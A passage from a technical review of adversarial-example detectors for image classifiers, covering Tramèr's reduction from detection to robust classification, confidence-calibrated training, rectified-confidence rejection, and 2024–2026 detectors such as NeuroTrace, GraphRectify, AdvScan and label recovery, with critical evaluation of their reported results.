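| Lee (Mahalanobis) | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Roth | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Xu | ImageNet | L2, 1.0 | 67% | 54% |

For twelve of the fourteen detectors, the claim implied the existence of a classifier better than the best available, yet none of the designers had mentioned such a breakthrough. Lee's claim would still be remarkable today, because it implies 81% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 10/255. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's analysis of the RobustBench leaderboard reaches 75.28% under AutoAttack at the smaller limit of 8/255.

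Some claims were impossible for simpler reasons. Raghuram's group also reported good results on MNIST against L2 changes of up to 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. An attacker allowed changes that large can often replace one real digit with another, and no detector could tell that the image had been changed.

The word "claim" is a little unfair to some of the designers. Most had tested only against fixed attacks, but Tramèr treats those results as estimates of the worst case. Xu's group, for example, had said only that feature squeezing would make an adaptive attack more complicated. The comparison still shows that the published numbers can't be taken as worst-case results.

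Direct attacks support this reading. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, had already tested the detectors by Lee and Ma on CIFAR-10, with thresholds that rejected at most 1% of correctly classified clean images. Attacks with a perturbation limit of 0.03, slightly under 8/255, caused error rates of 94.1% and 99.0%, although they targeted only the classifier and not the detectors.

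Passing this check does not show that a detector works. The performance claimed for Roth's detector was below what the best classifiers achieved, so the comparison gave no reason to doubt it, yet the detector had caught none of the attacks in the 2020 re-test. The check can flag suspicious claims, but a detector that passes it still needs to be tested with a strong adaptive attack.

### What the argument leaves open

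One PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network described earlier kept 46.95% accuracy at 8/255 but only 22.29% at 16/255. Tramèr's second construction would turn it into a detector with about 47% robust accuracy at 16/255, assuming that AutoAttack had found nearly all the adversarial examples. That is about twice the classifier's accuracy at the same distance, although the detector would fail to label more than half of the clean images.

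A fast robust detector could also exist where no fast robust classifier does. Researchers have constructed artificial tasks in which learning a robust classifier is computationally hard, under standard assumptions from cryptography. Those results don't carry over to detectors, because a detector would give only a slow classifier. Limits that hold for every classifier, however slow, do carry over at twice the distance. (Tramèr's paper gives half the distance for one such limit, a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, but his theorem supports only twice.)

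Results for defences with mathematical guarantees suggest that the factor of two is about right for current methods. On CIFAR-10, one certified classifier guaranteed 39% accuracy at 4/255, and a fast certified detector guaranteed 37% at 8/255. At the next pair of distances, the figures were 33% and 32%. The agreement is close, but it rests on only two comparisons. Tramèr himself considers the reduction less meaningful for certified defences, because anyone with unlimited computation could certify a robust classifier by checking every nearby image.

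The proof also requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. The usual measure for adversarial patches, which counts the pixels in one connected area, does not. If one copy of an image has a small patch in one corner and another copy has one in the opposite corner, each differs from the original by only a few pixels, but no small connected patch covers both changes.

The theorem also doesn't apply to detectors that only have to stop attackers who don't know about them, or to the rejection of images far from any clean one. A CIFAR-10 network can learn to reject images of house numbers without becoming any more robust near CIFAR-10 images. This limits the over-generalisation hypothesis as a basis for defence. If a rejection class could reliably reject every misclassified image within ε of the training distribution, it would also solve robust classification at ε/2. Rejecting unfamiliar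 inputs may be a useful way to approach robust classification, but it doesn't avoid the problem.

### Lowering confidence along the attack

The detectors that failed in 2017 and 2020 mostly relied on traces left by known attacks. Stutz and colleagues instead trained a network against an attack on its own rejection rule. The network rejects images it classifies with low confidence, so the training attack searches for the change within a limit ε that gives some wrong class the highest possible confidence.

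Ordinary adversarial training teaches the network to give the resulting image its correct label with full confidence. Stutz's group thought this was a poor lesson to extend beyond the training limit, since a network can't sensibly stay confident everywhere. In confidence-calibrated adversarial training, the target becomes less certain as the change δ grows:

target = λ·(correct label) + (1 − λ)·(equal probabilities for all classes)

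λ = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞/ε))^ρ, with ρ = 10

For a clean image, λ is 1 and the target for the correct class is 100%. With ten classes and a change of a tenth of ε, λ is 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35, and the target for the correct class is 0.35 + 0.65/10, or about 41%. This target falls to barely above 10% at half of ε and to exactly 10% at ε. Half of each training batch is clean images and half is attacked ones, and the loss is the usual cross-entropy with these targets.

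This can help where two classes lie close together. Suppose two images with different labels are exactly ε apart. Ordinary adversarial training requires each image's label to hold at the other image too, which creates a conflict. The new method requires only equal probabilities there, which favours neither class, so the clean image's own label determines the prediction. Stutz and colleagues proved that in this two-point example their method can classify both images correctly, while adversarial training can't.

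They tested the networks with seven kinds of attack, most of which directly maximised the confidence in a wrong class, and kept the worst result for each image. The thresholds rejected at most 1% of correctly classified clean images, and the adversarially trained networks in the table used the same rule. The error rates are calculated only over images that had at least one accepted version within the limit. The last column gives the share of random-noise images that the attacker could get the network to accept by altering them.

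| Data and training | Clean error | Training limit | Larger limit | L2 attack | Altered noise accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarial | 0.0% | 1.7% | 100% | 84.8% | 100% |
| MNIST, calibrated | 0.1% | 7.4% | 11.9% | 0.3% | 0% |
| SVHN, adversarial | 4.6% | 48.3% | 87.1% | 99.5% | 81.0% |
| SVHN, calibrated | 2.1% | 39.1% | 53.1% | 29.0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 18.3% | 59.9% | 90.3% | 98.3% | 72.5% |
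| CIFAR-10, calibrated | 6.7% | 68.4% | 92.4% | 52.2% | 0% |

The training limit was 0.3 on MNIST and 0.03 on the colour datasets, and the larger limits were 0.4 and 0.06. The L2 attacks could change an image by up to 3 on MNIST and 2 on the others. Neither network had trained on the larger changes, the L2 changes or the noise, so the last three columns are the main evidence for the method. The method was much more robust than adversarial training against most of these attacks, but it did worse against the CIFAR-10 attack it had trained on.

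The CIFAR-10 results also show a difference between two problems that the over-generalisation hypothesis links. The calibrated network never gave a confident answer to altered noise, but an attacker could still get a wrong label accepted for more than two thirds of the photographs. The network's confidence was low in empty regions of the input space, but not throughout the small gaps near real images.

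Without a threshold, the calibrated CIFAR-10 network mislabelled 10.1% of clean images. The reported rates imply that with the threshold it rejected only about 5% of clean images, most of which it would otherwise have mislabelled. Allowing it to reject 5% of correctly classified images instead of 1% improved the results only slightly.

The robustness of Stutz and colleagues' network was harder to measure than that of an adversarially trained network. On SVHN, the most effective single run of an attack caused 23.6% errors on their network, while the worst result over all attacks and 84 restarts was 39.1%. For the adversarially trained network, the figures were 52.1% and 56.0%. Stutz and colleagues take the larger gap as a sign that their network is harder to attack. It is also a sign that gradients are a poor guide near the network's images, in which case a different attack might cause more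 errors.

### Two scores for rejection

Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, changed the detector's goal to rejecting images that the network mislabels, whether or not anyone had tampered with them. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly labels about half of all adversarial examples, so rejecting every altered image would throw away many correct answers.

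The ideal score for telling correct labels from wrong ones is the probability that the network gives to the correct class, called the true confidence. If an altered image of a cat gets 70% for "truck", its true confidence can be at most 30%. If the network labels a cat correctly with 70% confidence, its true confidence is also 70%. Among images that the network labels with more than 50% confidence, the true confidence is therefore above 50% for every correct label and below 50% for every wrong one.

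Nobody can compute the true confidence without knowing the right answer, so Pang and colleagues trained the network to predict it. A small additional network reads the classifier's features and outputs a number A(x) between 0 and 1, which scales the ordinary confidence down:

R = confidence × A(x)

They call R the rectified confidence. With T as the true confidence, the extra training loss is:

−T·log R − (1 − T)·log(1 − R)

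This term is smallest when R equals T. The classifier and the additional network are trained together on adversarial examples to minimise the sum of this term and the usual classification loss.

The coupled rule accepts an image only if it passes two tests:

confidence > 1/(2 − ξ) and R > 1/2

One version of the condition allows A(x) to differ from its ideal value by up to ξ/2. If ξ is 0.2, the confidence must exceed 56% and A(x) may be off by 0.1. For the altered cat with 70% for "truck" and 30% for "cat", the ideal A is 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. Even if A is 0.53, R is only 0.37 and the system rejects the image. For a correctly labelled cat with 70% confidence, the ideal A is 1. If A is 0.9, R is 0.63 and the system accepts the image. Pang and colleagues proved that the rule separates right from wrong labels whenever A is accurate enough.

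The guarantee depends mostly on that condition. An attacker will look for images where A is wrong, and the defender can't check A's error without the correct label. Pang and colleagues discuss Tramèr's result and suggest that learning A to within ξ = 0.1 is about as hard as a classification task with 20 classes. But they use the performance of certified classifiers to estimate how hard it is to keep A accurate everywhere around an image, which brings back the problem Tramèr described. They also acknowledge that the guarantee covers only some inputs; in one test, it covered about half of the adversarial examples.

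The coupled rule is also hard to set to a chosen rejection rate, so the main comparisons use R alone. The table gives the accuracy on accepted CIFAR-10 images when the system may reject at most 5% of correctly classified images. The attacks targeted only the classifier.

| Training | Score used for rejection | Clean | PGD, 8/255 | PGD, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | Confidence | 86.52% | 57.30% | 34.77% |
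| PGD adversarial training | Rectified confidence | 86.91% | 58.21% | 35.32% |
| Confidence-calibrated | Confidence | 92.44% | 51.68% | 45.12% |
| Confidence-calibrated | Rectified confidence | 94.12% | 53.89% | 48.02% |

The new score helped in every row, but usually by only one to three percentage points. A perfect score could help much more. In a similar test with a weaker PGD attack, an adversarially trained network's accuracy was 53.58% without rejection and 57.23% with a confidence threshold. Rejecting by the true confidence would have raised accuracy to 88.75%. On clean images, the confidence threshold raised accuracy from 82.67% to 87.39%, which implies that it rejected about one clean image in ten.

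Stronger attacks on the classifier changed the ranking. An attack that tried several target classes cut the confidence-calibrated network's accuracy at 8/255 from 51.68% to 34.21%, or 36.48% with the rectified score. PGD adversarial training with the rectified score kept 56.18%. The low figures for calibrated training agree fairly well with Stutz's own worst-case result, and they show that a single PGD attack can overstate such a network's robustness.

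Pang and colleagues then tried five adaptive attacks against the classifier and the rejection score together, with 500 steps and ten restarts each. They report that their method still did better than a plain confidence threshold. They also adapted the Carlini–Wagner attack to look for the smallest change that would fool both parts. On CIFAR-10, the average L2 distance was 0.87 for fooling the classifier alone and 3.28 for fooling both. With two other rejection methods, the distances for fooling both were 2.70 and 2.42.

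The increase to 3.28 overstates the protection in normal use. An attack counted as successful only if its rejection score was above the median for the training images, a threshold that would reject about half of those images. At a threshold that rejected only 5% of correctly classified images, an attacker could stop at a lower score and would probably need a smaller change.

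## 2024–2026: Detectors that read a network's internal activity or power use

Many of the detectors proposed since the re-tests of 2020 measure what happens inside the network, or inside the chip that runs it, while it processes an image. The side network and the density score of 2017 already used the activity of an inner layer, but adaptive attacks evaded both. The newer designs collect more information, so an attacker has more to imitate.

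*GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) describes several of these signals. A 2024 detector called BEYOND compares an image with slightly altered copies of itself. One 2025 method checks for sudden changes between neighbouring layers, and another compares the network's output with that of a second network.

### One graph per image

Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroTrace*, suggest that an adversarial change disturbs the flow of information through the whole network, not just the activity of one layer. Their detector turns each run of the classifier into a graph, a set of nodes joined by connections:

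1. Run the image through the classifier. Each filter in a convolutional layer, and each unit in a fully connected one, becomes a node.
2. Describe each node by the average of its output, the L2 length of its output and how much of the output is zero. Drop the nodes whose activity is below a threshold.
3. Connect each node to the later nodes that use its output, and label the connection with the classifier's own weight.
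4. Give the graph to a second network, which updates every node three times from its neighbours, averages the nodes and returns the probability that the image is adversarial.

Like Metzen's group, Ben Hmida and colleagues trained the second network on labelled ordinary and adversarial examples. They attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier with six methods, three that used its gradients (the one-step sign method, PGD and AutoAttack's APGD) and three that did not need its parameters, including Square Attack. When they trained and tested the detector on the same attack, it caught 89% to 99% of the adversarial images at a false positive rate of 1%. A single detector trained on all six attacks caught at least 99.5% of the images from each attack.

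These attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3, almost ten times the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255. Changes of that size are obvious in a colour photograph, so the results are weak evidence of how well the detector handles small perturbations. Larger changes are usually easier to detect, although Ben Hmida and colleagues describe the large limit as a stress test for the detector.

They also trained the detector on the gradient attacks and tested it on the others, then did the reverse. It caught 93% to 100% of the attacks it had not been trained on, a result they consider their strongest evidence. But the test was very small. The published percentages are all consistent with a sample of 30 ordinary and 30 adversarial images, where a single false alarm gives a false positive rate of 3.3%.

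It is unclear how much the graph contributes. The classifier's weights are the same for every image, so the connections can differ only if step 2 drops different nodes. For three of the attacks, the graphs had the same average number of nodes, 2,330, and almost the same number of connections. The detector may therefore rely mainly on the activity of individual nodes, as older detectors do. Ben Hmida and colleagues leave to future work the experiment that would settle this.

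The NeuroTrace paper compares its detector with CIGA, a 2024 detector that builds smaller graphs from the nodes most important to a prediction. NeuroTrace detected 99.75% of the PGD examples and CIGA detected 90.09%. But CIGA learns only from ordinary images, while this version of NeuroTrace seems to be the one trained on all six attacks, including PGD.

The detector also needs a lot of computation. Ben Hmida and colleagues estimate 15 to 25 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image in one part of the paper, but they measured 16 to 21 seconds. The longer times are probably right, because their discussion also refers to tens of seconds. Each graph takes up 5.3 megabytes, about 1,700 times as much as the image. They recommend the method for audits and post-incident investigations, where delay matters less.

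They acknowledge that they did not try an adaptive attack. Tramèr's reduction from detection to classification gives a reason to expect one to succeed. If the detector's results against PGD held for every attack, they would imply that a classifier exists with about 84% accuracy at a limit of 0.15, or 38/255. The PGD-trained network described earlier had only 11.48% accuracy at the smaller limit of 32/255.

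### Moving a detector to another network

A detector that reads inner layers stops working when its owner replaces the classifier, because the new network represents images differently. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's GraphRectify keeps most of the old detector and learns a translation for the new network.

The original detector reads the classifier's activity at four stages. At each stage, it averages each channel's output over the image, and a small learned layer converts the averages into a node of 128 numbers. The detector connects nodes whose vectors point in similar directions, exchanges information between them twice, and converts the result into a probability that the image is adversarial.

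To move the detector, Vashagh and Razavi-Far freeze the part that handles the connections and train new conversion layers for the new classifier. They also run the old classifier on the same image and use its nodes to correct the new ones:

corrected node = v + 0.1·tanh(R(v, u))

Here v is a node from the new classifier, u is the matching node from the old one, and R is a small trained network. Because tanh stays between −1 and 1, no number in the node can change by more than 0.1. The system needs both classifiers for every image, even after training.

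They tested three moves between convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10, a collection of object photographs with far fewer labelled images. All four test attacks were designed both to raise the classifier's loss and to avoid detection, within a perturbation limit of 8/255. The table shows the AUC averaged over the three datasets, the three moves and five amounts of training data for the new network.

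| Attack | New detector trained from scratch | GraphRectify |
|---|---|---|
| One-step sign | 83.6% | 83.6% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 81.0% | 87.4% |
| APGD-style, 100 steps | 87.7% | 91.2% |
| Carlini–Wagner style, 40 steps | 83.5% | 88.5% |
| Average | 84.0% | 87.7% |

Transferring the old detector helped, most on SVHN, where the AUC rose from 81.9% to 93.8%. With only 1% of the training data, though, training a new detector from scratch worked better. Without any training on the new network, the old detector had an AUC of 29.9%, so it usually rated adversarial images as less suspicious than ordinary ones.

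The absolute level of protection is modest. At the fixed threshold, the detector classified 70.8% of the images correctly. Vashagh and Razavi-Far don't give a false positive rate. As a rough estimate, an AUC of 87.7% would mean catching about a quarter of the attacks at a 1% false positive rate, if the scores for ordinary and adversarial images followed bell curves of equal width.

Stronger attacks might lower these figures further. An attack with 100 steps should evade the detector at least as well as one with a single step, yet the detector did best against the 100-step attack. Some one-step images may have failed to fool the classifier and so looked more ordinary. Another likely cause is that the attacks gave fixed, equal weight to fooling the classifier and evading the detector. Once an image has a wrong label, the cross-entropy loss still rewards making the network more confident in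 that label, which uses up part of the allowed change without helping the image evade the detector. Yin and colleagues had made a similar mistake when testing their own detector. The original Carlini–Wagner attack avoids it.

### Power use on a microcontroller

In *AdvScan*, Paul and Zuzak (2026) look for signs of an attack in a chip's power use. Their method is for small devices whose owner has bought a classifier as a sealed program and can't inspect its layers. The owner can still measure the voltage across a resistor inserted into the power supply. The attacker may know the classifier's parameters but has no physical access to the device.

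Before using the device, the owner prepares a reference for each class:

1. Record the power trace for about 100 ordinary inputs of that class while the chip computes the network's final layer.
2. Filter out everything except a narrow band around 26.25 MHz, where the chip's activity produces a steady peak.
3. Choose one trace as the template and compute its correlation with each of the others. A correlation of 1 means that two traces rise and fall together perfectly.

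When a new input arrives, the system filters its trace in the same way and compares it with the template for the class that the network predicted. For a single trace, the test statistic is:

t = (correlation of the new trace − average correlation of ordinary traces) / standard deviation of ordinary traces

Suppose the ordinary traces for "cat" have an average correlation of 0.90 with the template and a standard deviation of 0.01. Paul and Zuzak's threshold, a probability of one in 100,000, corresponds to roughly four and a half standard deviations. The system would therefore pass a trace with a correlation of 0.88, which is two standard deviations below the average, and flag one at 0.84, which is six below.

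They tested the method on two microcontrollers with MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of spoken commands. The attacks were the one-step sign method and PGD, with changes of up to 0.1 per value, and three versions of the Carlini–Wagner attack. Of 318,400 ordinary and adversarial inputs, the detector got 40 wrong. All 40 were missed attacks, and there were no false alarms. (The abstract gives 99.984% as the share of attacks detected, but this is the overall accuracy on one of the two chips.)

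Classification and detection together took about 2.6 milliseconds on the chip, including 0.96 milliseconds for classification. Sending the trace to a second chip raised the total to between 13 and 871 milliseconds, depending on the connection.

The fast version may not detect as well as the overall result suggests. A device has to take more than 52.5 million readings per second to record a 26.25 MHz signal faithfully. The external converter takes 105 million, but the converters built into the chips take only about 5 million. Sampling at the lower rate distorts the signal that the filter is meant to isolate, though it doesn't necessarily destroy the information. Paul and Zuzak don't report separate detection rates for the two setups.

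Their explanation of why the method works also has a gap. They altered images of the digit 0 so that the network read them as 6, and showed that the final layer's activity was far from its average for ordinary 0s. But this layer's outputs are the class scores, so a real 6 would be far from that average too. Their comparison of power traces is sounder, because it used the template for 6.

Paul and Zuzak tested an attacker who knows about the detector and shrinks a large perturbation until the detector no longer flags the input. They repeated each attack 500 times, starting from one representative image each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. By the time the input escaped detection, the perturbation was always too small to fool the classifier. This is a weak adaptive attack because it changes only the size of the perturbation and doesn't search for one that produces a normal power trace.

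An attacker could search for such an image without measuring any power. The final layer computes its scores from the features it receives, so if an altered 0 produced nearly the same features as a typical 6, the layer would carry out nearly the same computation as for a real 6 and should draw nearly the same power. Tramèr and colleagues evaded Roth's detector in a similar way, by imitating the logits of a real image from another class.

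### Attacking a suspicious image again

Rejecting adversarial images isn't enough for some uses, because a car that rejects an image of an altered stop sign still fails to stop. In *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026) therefore try to recover the original label of an image that a detector has flagged.

Their method attacks the image a second time. It computes the gradient of the loss for the current label, which it assumes to be wrong, and moves the image in the direction that raises this loss until the label changes. It then returns the new label. Suppose an altered cat picture has logits of 2.1 for truck, 2.0 for cat and 0 for dog. Pushing the picture away from "truck" will probably change the label to "cat". If the cat and dog logits were swapped, the method would probably return "dog".

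This works because many attacks stop just past the decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, the Carlini–Wagner examples were at an L2 distance of 0.157 from their originals, and a second attack with small sign steps needed an average change of only 0.0005 to restore the original label.

Morimoto and colleagues tested their method with seven attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using 1,000 successful adversarial examples for each combination of attack and dataset. For untargeted attacks, the method recovered over 90% of the original labels in every case. It also recovered at least 97.9% for a spoken-command classifier.

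Targeted attacks were harder to undo, especially when the attacker chose a class to which the network had assigned a low probability. The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 labels recovered with DeepFool as the second attack. The last column gives the average L2 size of the first attack's changes when it targeted the fifth most likely class.

| First attack | Untargeted | Second most likely class | Third | Fifth | Size of change for the fifth |
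|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step sign | 99.1% | 96.6% | 27.1% | 12.2% | 9.18 |
| Iterated sign | 99.7% | 99.4% | 93.6% | 84.7% | 0.44 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 99.8% | 99.7% | 93.4% | 84.5% | 0.27 |

The large one-step changes move an image so far that the nearest boundary often leads to a third class. An attacker who knows about the method could aim for such a point, or use a higher confidence margin κ to move the image further from the boundary. Morimoto and colleagues did not test an attack designed to defeat the recovery.

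The method changes the label of every image it receives, so it also depends heavily on the detector that selects those images. If the detector flags an ordinary photograph by mistake, the second attack turns a correct label into a wrong one. Morimoto and colleagues combined their method with a detector called A²D, which counts how many steps an attack needs to change an image's label and flags images that need unusually few. Depending on the dataset and settings, A²D wrongly flagged between 4% and 17% of ordinary images.

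With one of these settings on CIFAR-10, the combined system correctly labelled 89.0% of adversarial images but only 86.6% of ordinary ones. If one image in a thousand were adversarial, the system would mislabel about 134 ordinary images for each adversarial one.

### Diffusion models

A diffusion model is a network that learns to remove noise from images, usually to generate new ones. Defenders can use one to clean an image before classifying it, or to reconstruct the image and measure how much it changes. The second use resembles Spigler's autoencoder score, but with a far better model of natural images.

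*Beyond Classification* (2025) tests the cleaning approach, which adds noise to an image and then uses the diffusion model to remove both the noise and any adversarial change. The defence was effective against every attack tested when it added a lot of noise. Adding little noise preserved performance on clean images but left the defence vulnerable to attacks whose calculations included the diffusion step. The paper treats this as a trade-off between security and usefulness.

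*Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) suggests a possible weakness in the reconstruction approach, though it studied a related task, telling photographs from AI-generated images. It attacked three reconstruction-based detectors, each trained on the output of four image generators. They worked reliably on unaltered images, but their accuracy fell to almost zero in every case after 100 steps of PGD aimed at the detector itself, with a limit of 8/255. The result doesn't carry over directly to detectors of adversarial examples, which would use reconstruction for a different purpose. But it shows that a good model of natural images doesn't protect a detector from an attacker who has its gradients.

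### The four systems compared

The table puts the four main systems side by side. The last column describes A²D followed by the second attack.

| | NeuroTrace | GraphRectify | AdvScan | A²D and second attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Activity and connections across layers | Activity at four stages of two networks | Power use during the final layer | Number of steps needed to change the label |
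| Data | CIFAR-10, two malware collections | CIFAR-10, STL-10, SVHN | MNIST, CIFAR-10, spoken commands | MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet |
| Attacks | Six on images, two on malware | Four | Sign method, PGD, three Carlini–Wagner versions | One-step and iterated sign, saliency map, Carlini–Wagner |
| Detection | 89–99% on CIFAR-10 | AUC of 87.7% | 40 missed attacks in 318,400 inputs | 52–100%, depending on attack and settings |
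| False positives | 1% | not given | none | 4–17% |
| Running cost | 16–21 seconds per CIFAR-10 image | An extra run through the old classifier | About 1.6 milliseconds extra on the chip | Repeated attacks on each image, time not given |
| Adaptive attack | None | Four, with fixed weights; they produced the AUC above | Smaller perturbations only; none succeeded | None |

The detection figures can't be used to rank the four systems. GraphRectify looks the weakest, but it had the hardest test, since only its figure comes from attacks aimed at the detector.

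### A different trace or an unfamiliar image

NeuroTrace and GraphRectify both train on labelled ordinary and adversarial images, so any consistent difference between the two groups is enough for detection, even if the adversarial examples aren't out-of-distribution. That difference may be a side effect of how the attacks work, as it was for several of the 2017 detectors.

AdvScan is closer to the over-generalisation idea because it learns only from ordinary inputs and flags whatever departs from them. However, it measures whether the power trace is unusual rather than whether the image is unfamiliar. Paul and Zuzak point out that a hardware fault, an ageing chip or a change to the model could also trigger it.

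A simple way to separate the two possibilities would be to give a CIFAR-10 detector unaltered photographs of house numbers, which none of the four studies did. If the detector flagged them as often as it flags attacks, it would probably be responding to unfamiliar images in general. If it accepted them, it would be responding to something specific to attacks.

In a small AdvScan experiment, Paul and Zuzak measured the power trace at each layer for one adversarial input per network. The early layers' traces barely distinguished it from ordinary inputs, and the final layer's trace distinguished it best. A small change that grows from layer to layer, as the linear explanation predicts, would produce this pattern. If the image were unfamiliar from the start, one might expect the early traces to differ clearly too. But electrical noise could have hidden a weak early difference, and a single input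 per network is very little evidence.

The label recovery results are harder to fit with the idea that adversarial examples lie in regions the training data don't cover. As a comparison, Morimoto and colleagues added random noise to each adversarial image 25 times and took the most common label. If the boundary near the image were flat, at most about half of the noisy copies would return to the original class. With a well-chosen amount of noise, the vote recovered 98.8% of the original labels for iterated sign attacks on ImageNet. The network must therefore assign the correct class to most of the space around these images and the wrong class only to a narrow region. To be consistent with this result, the coverage explanation would require that coverage fails in that narrow region even though the network labels nearly everything around it correctly.
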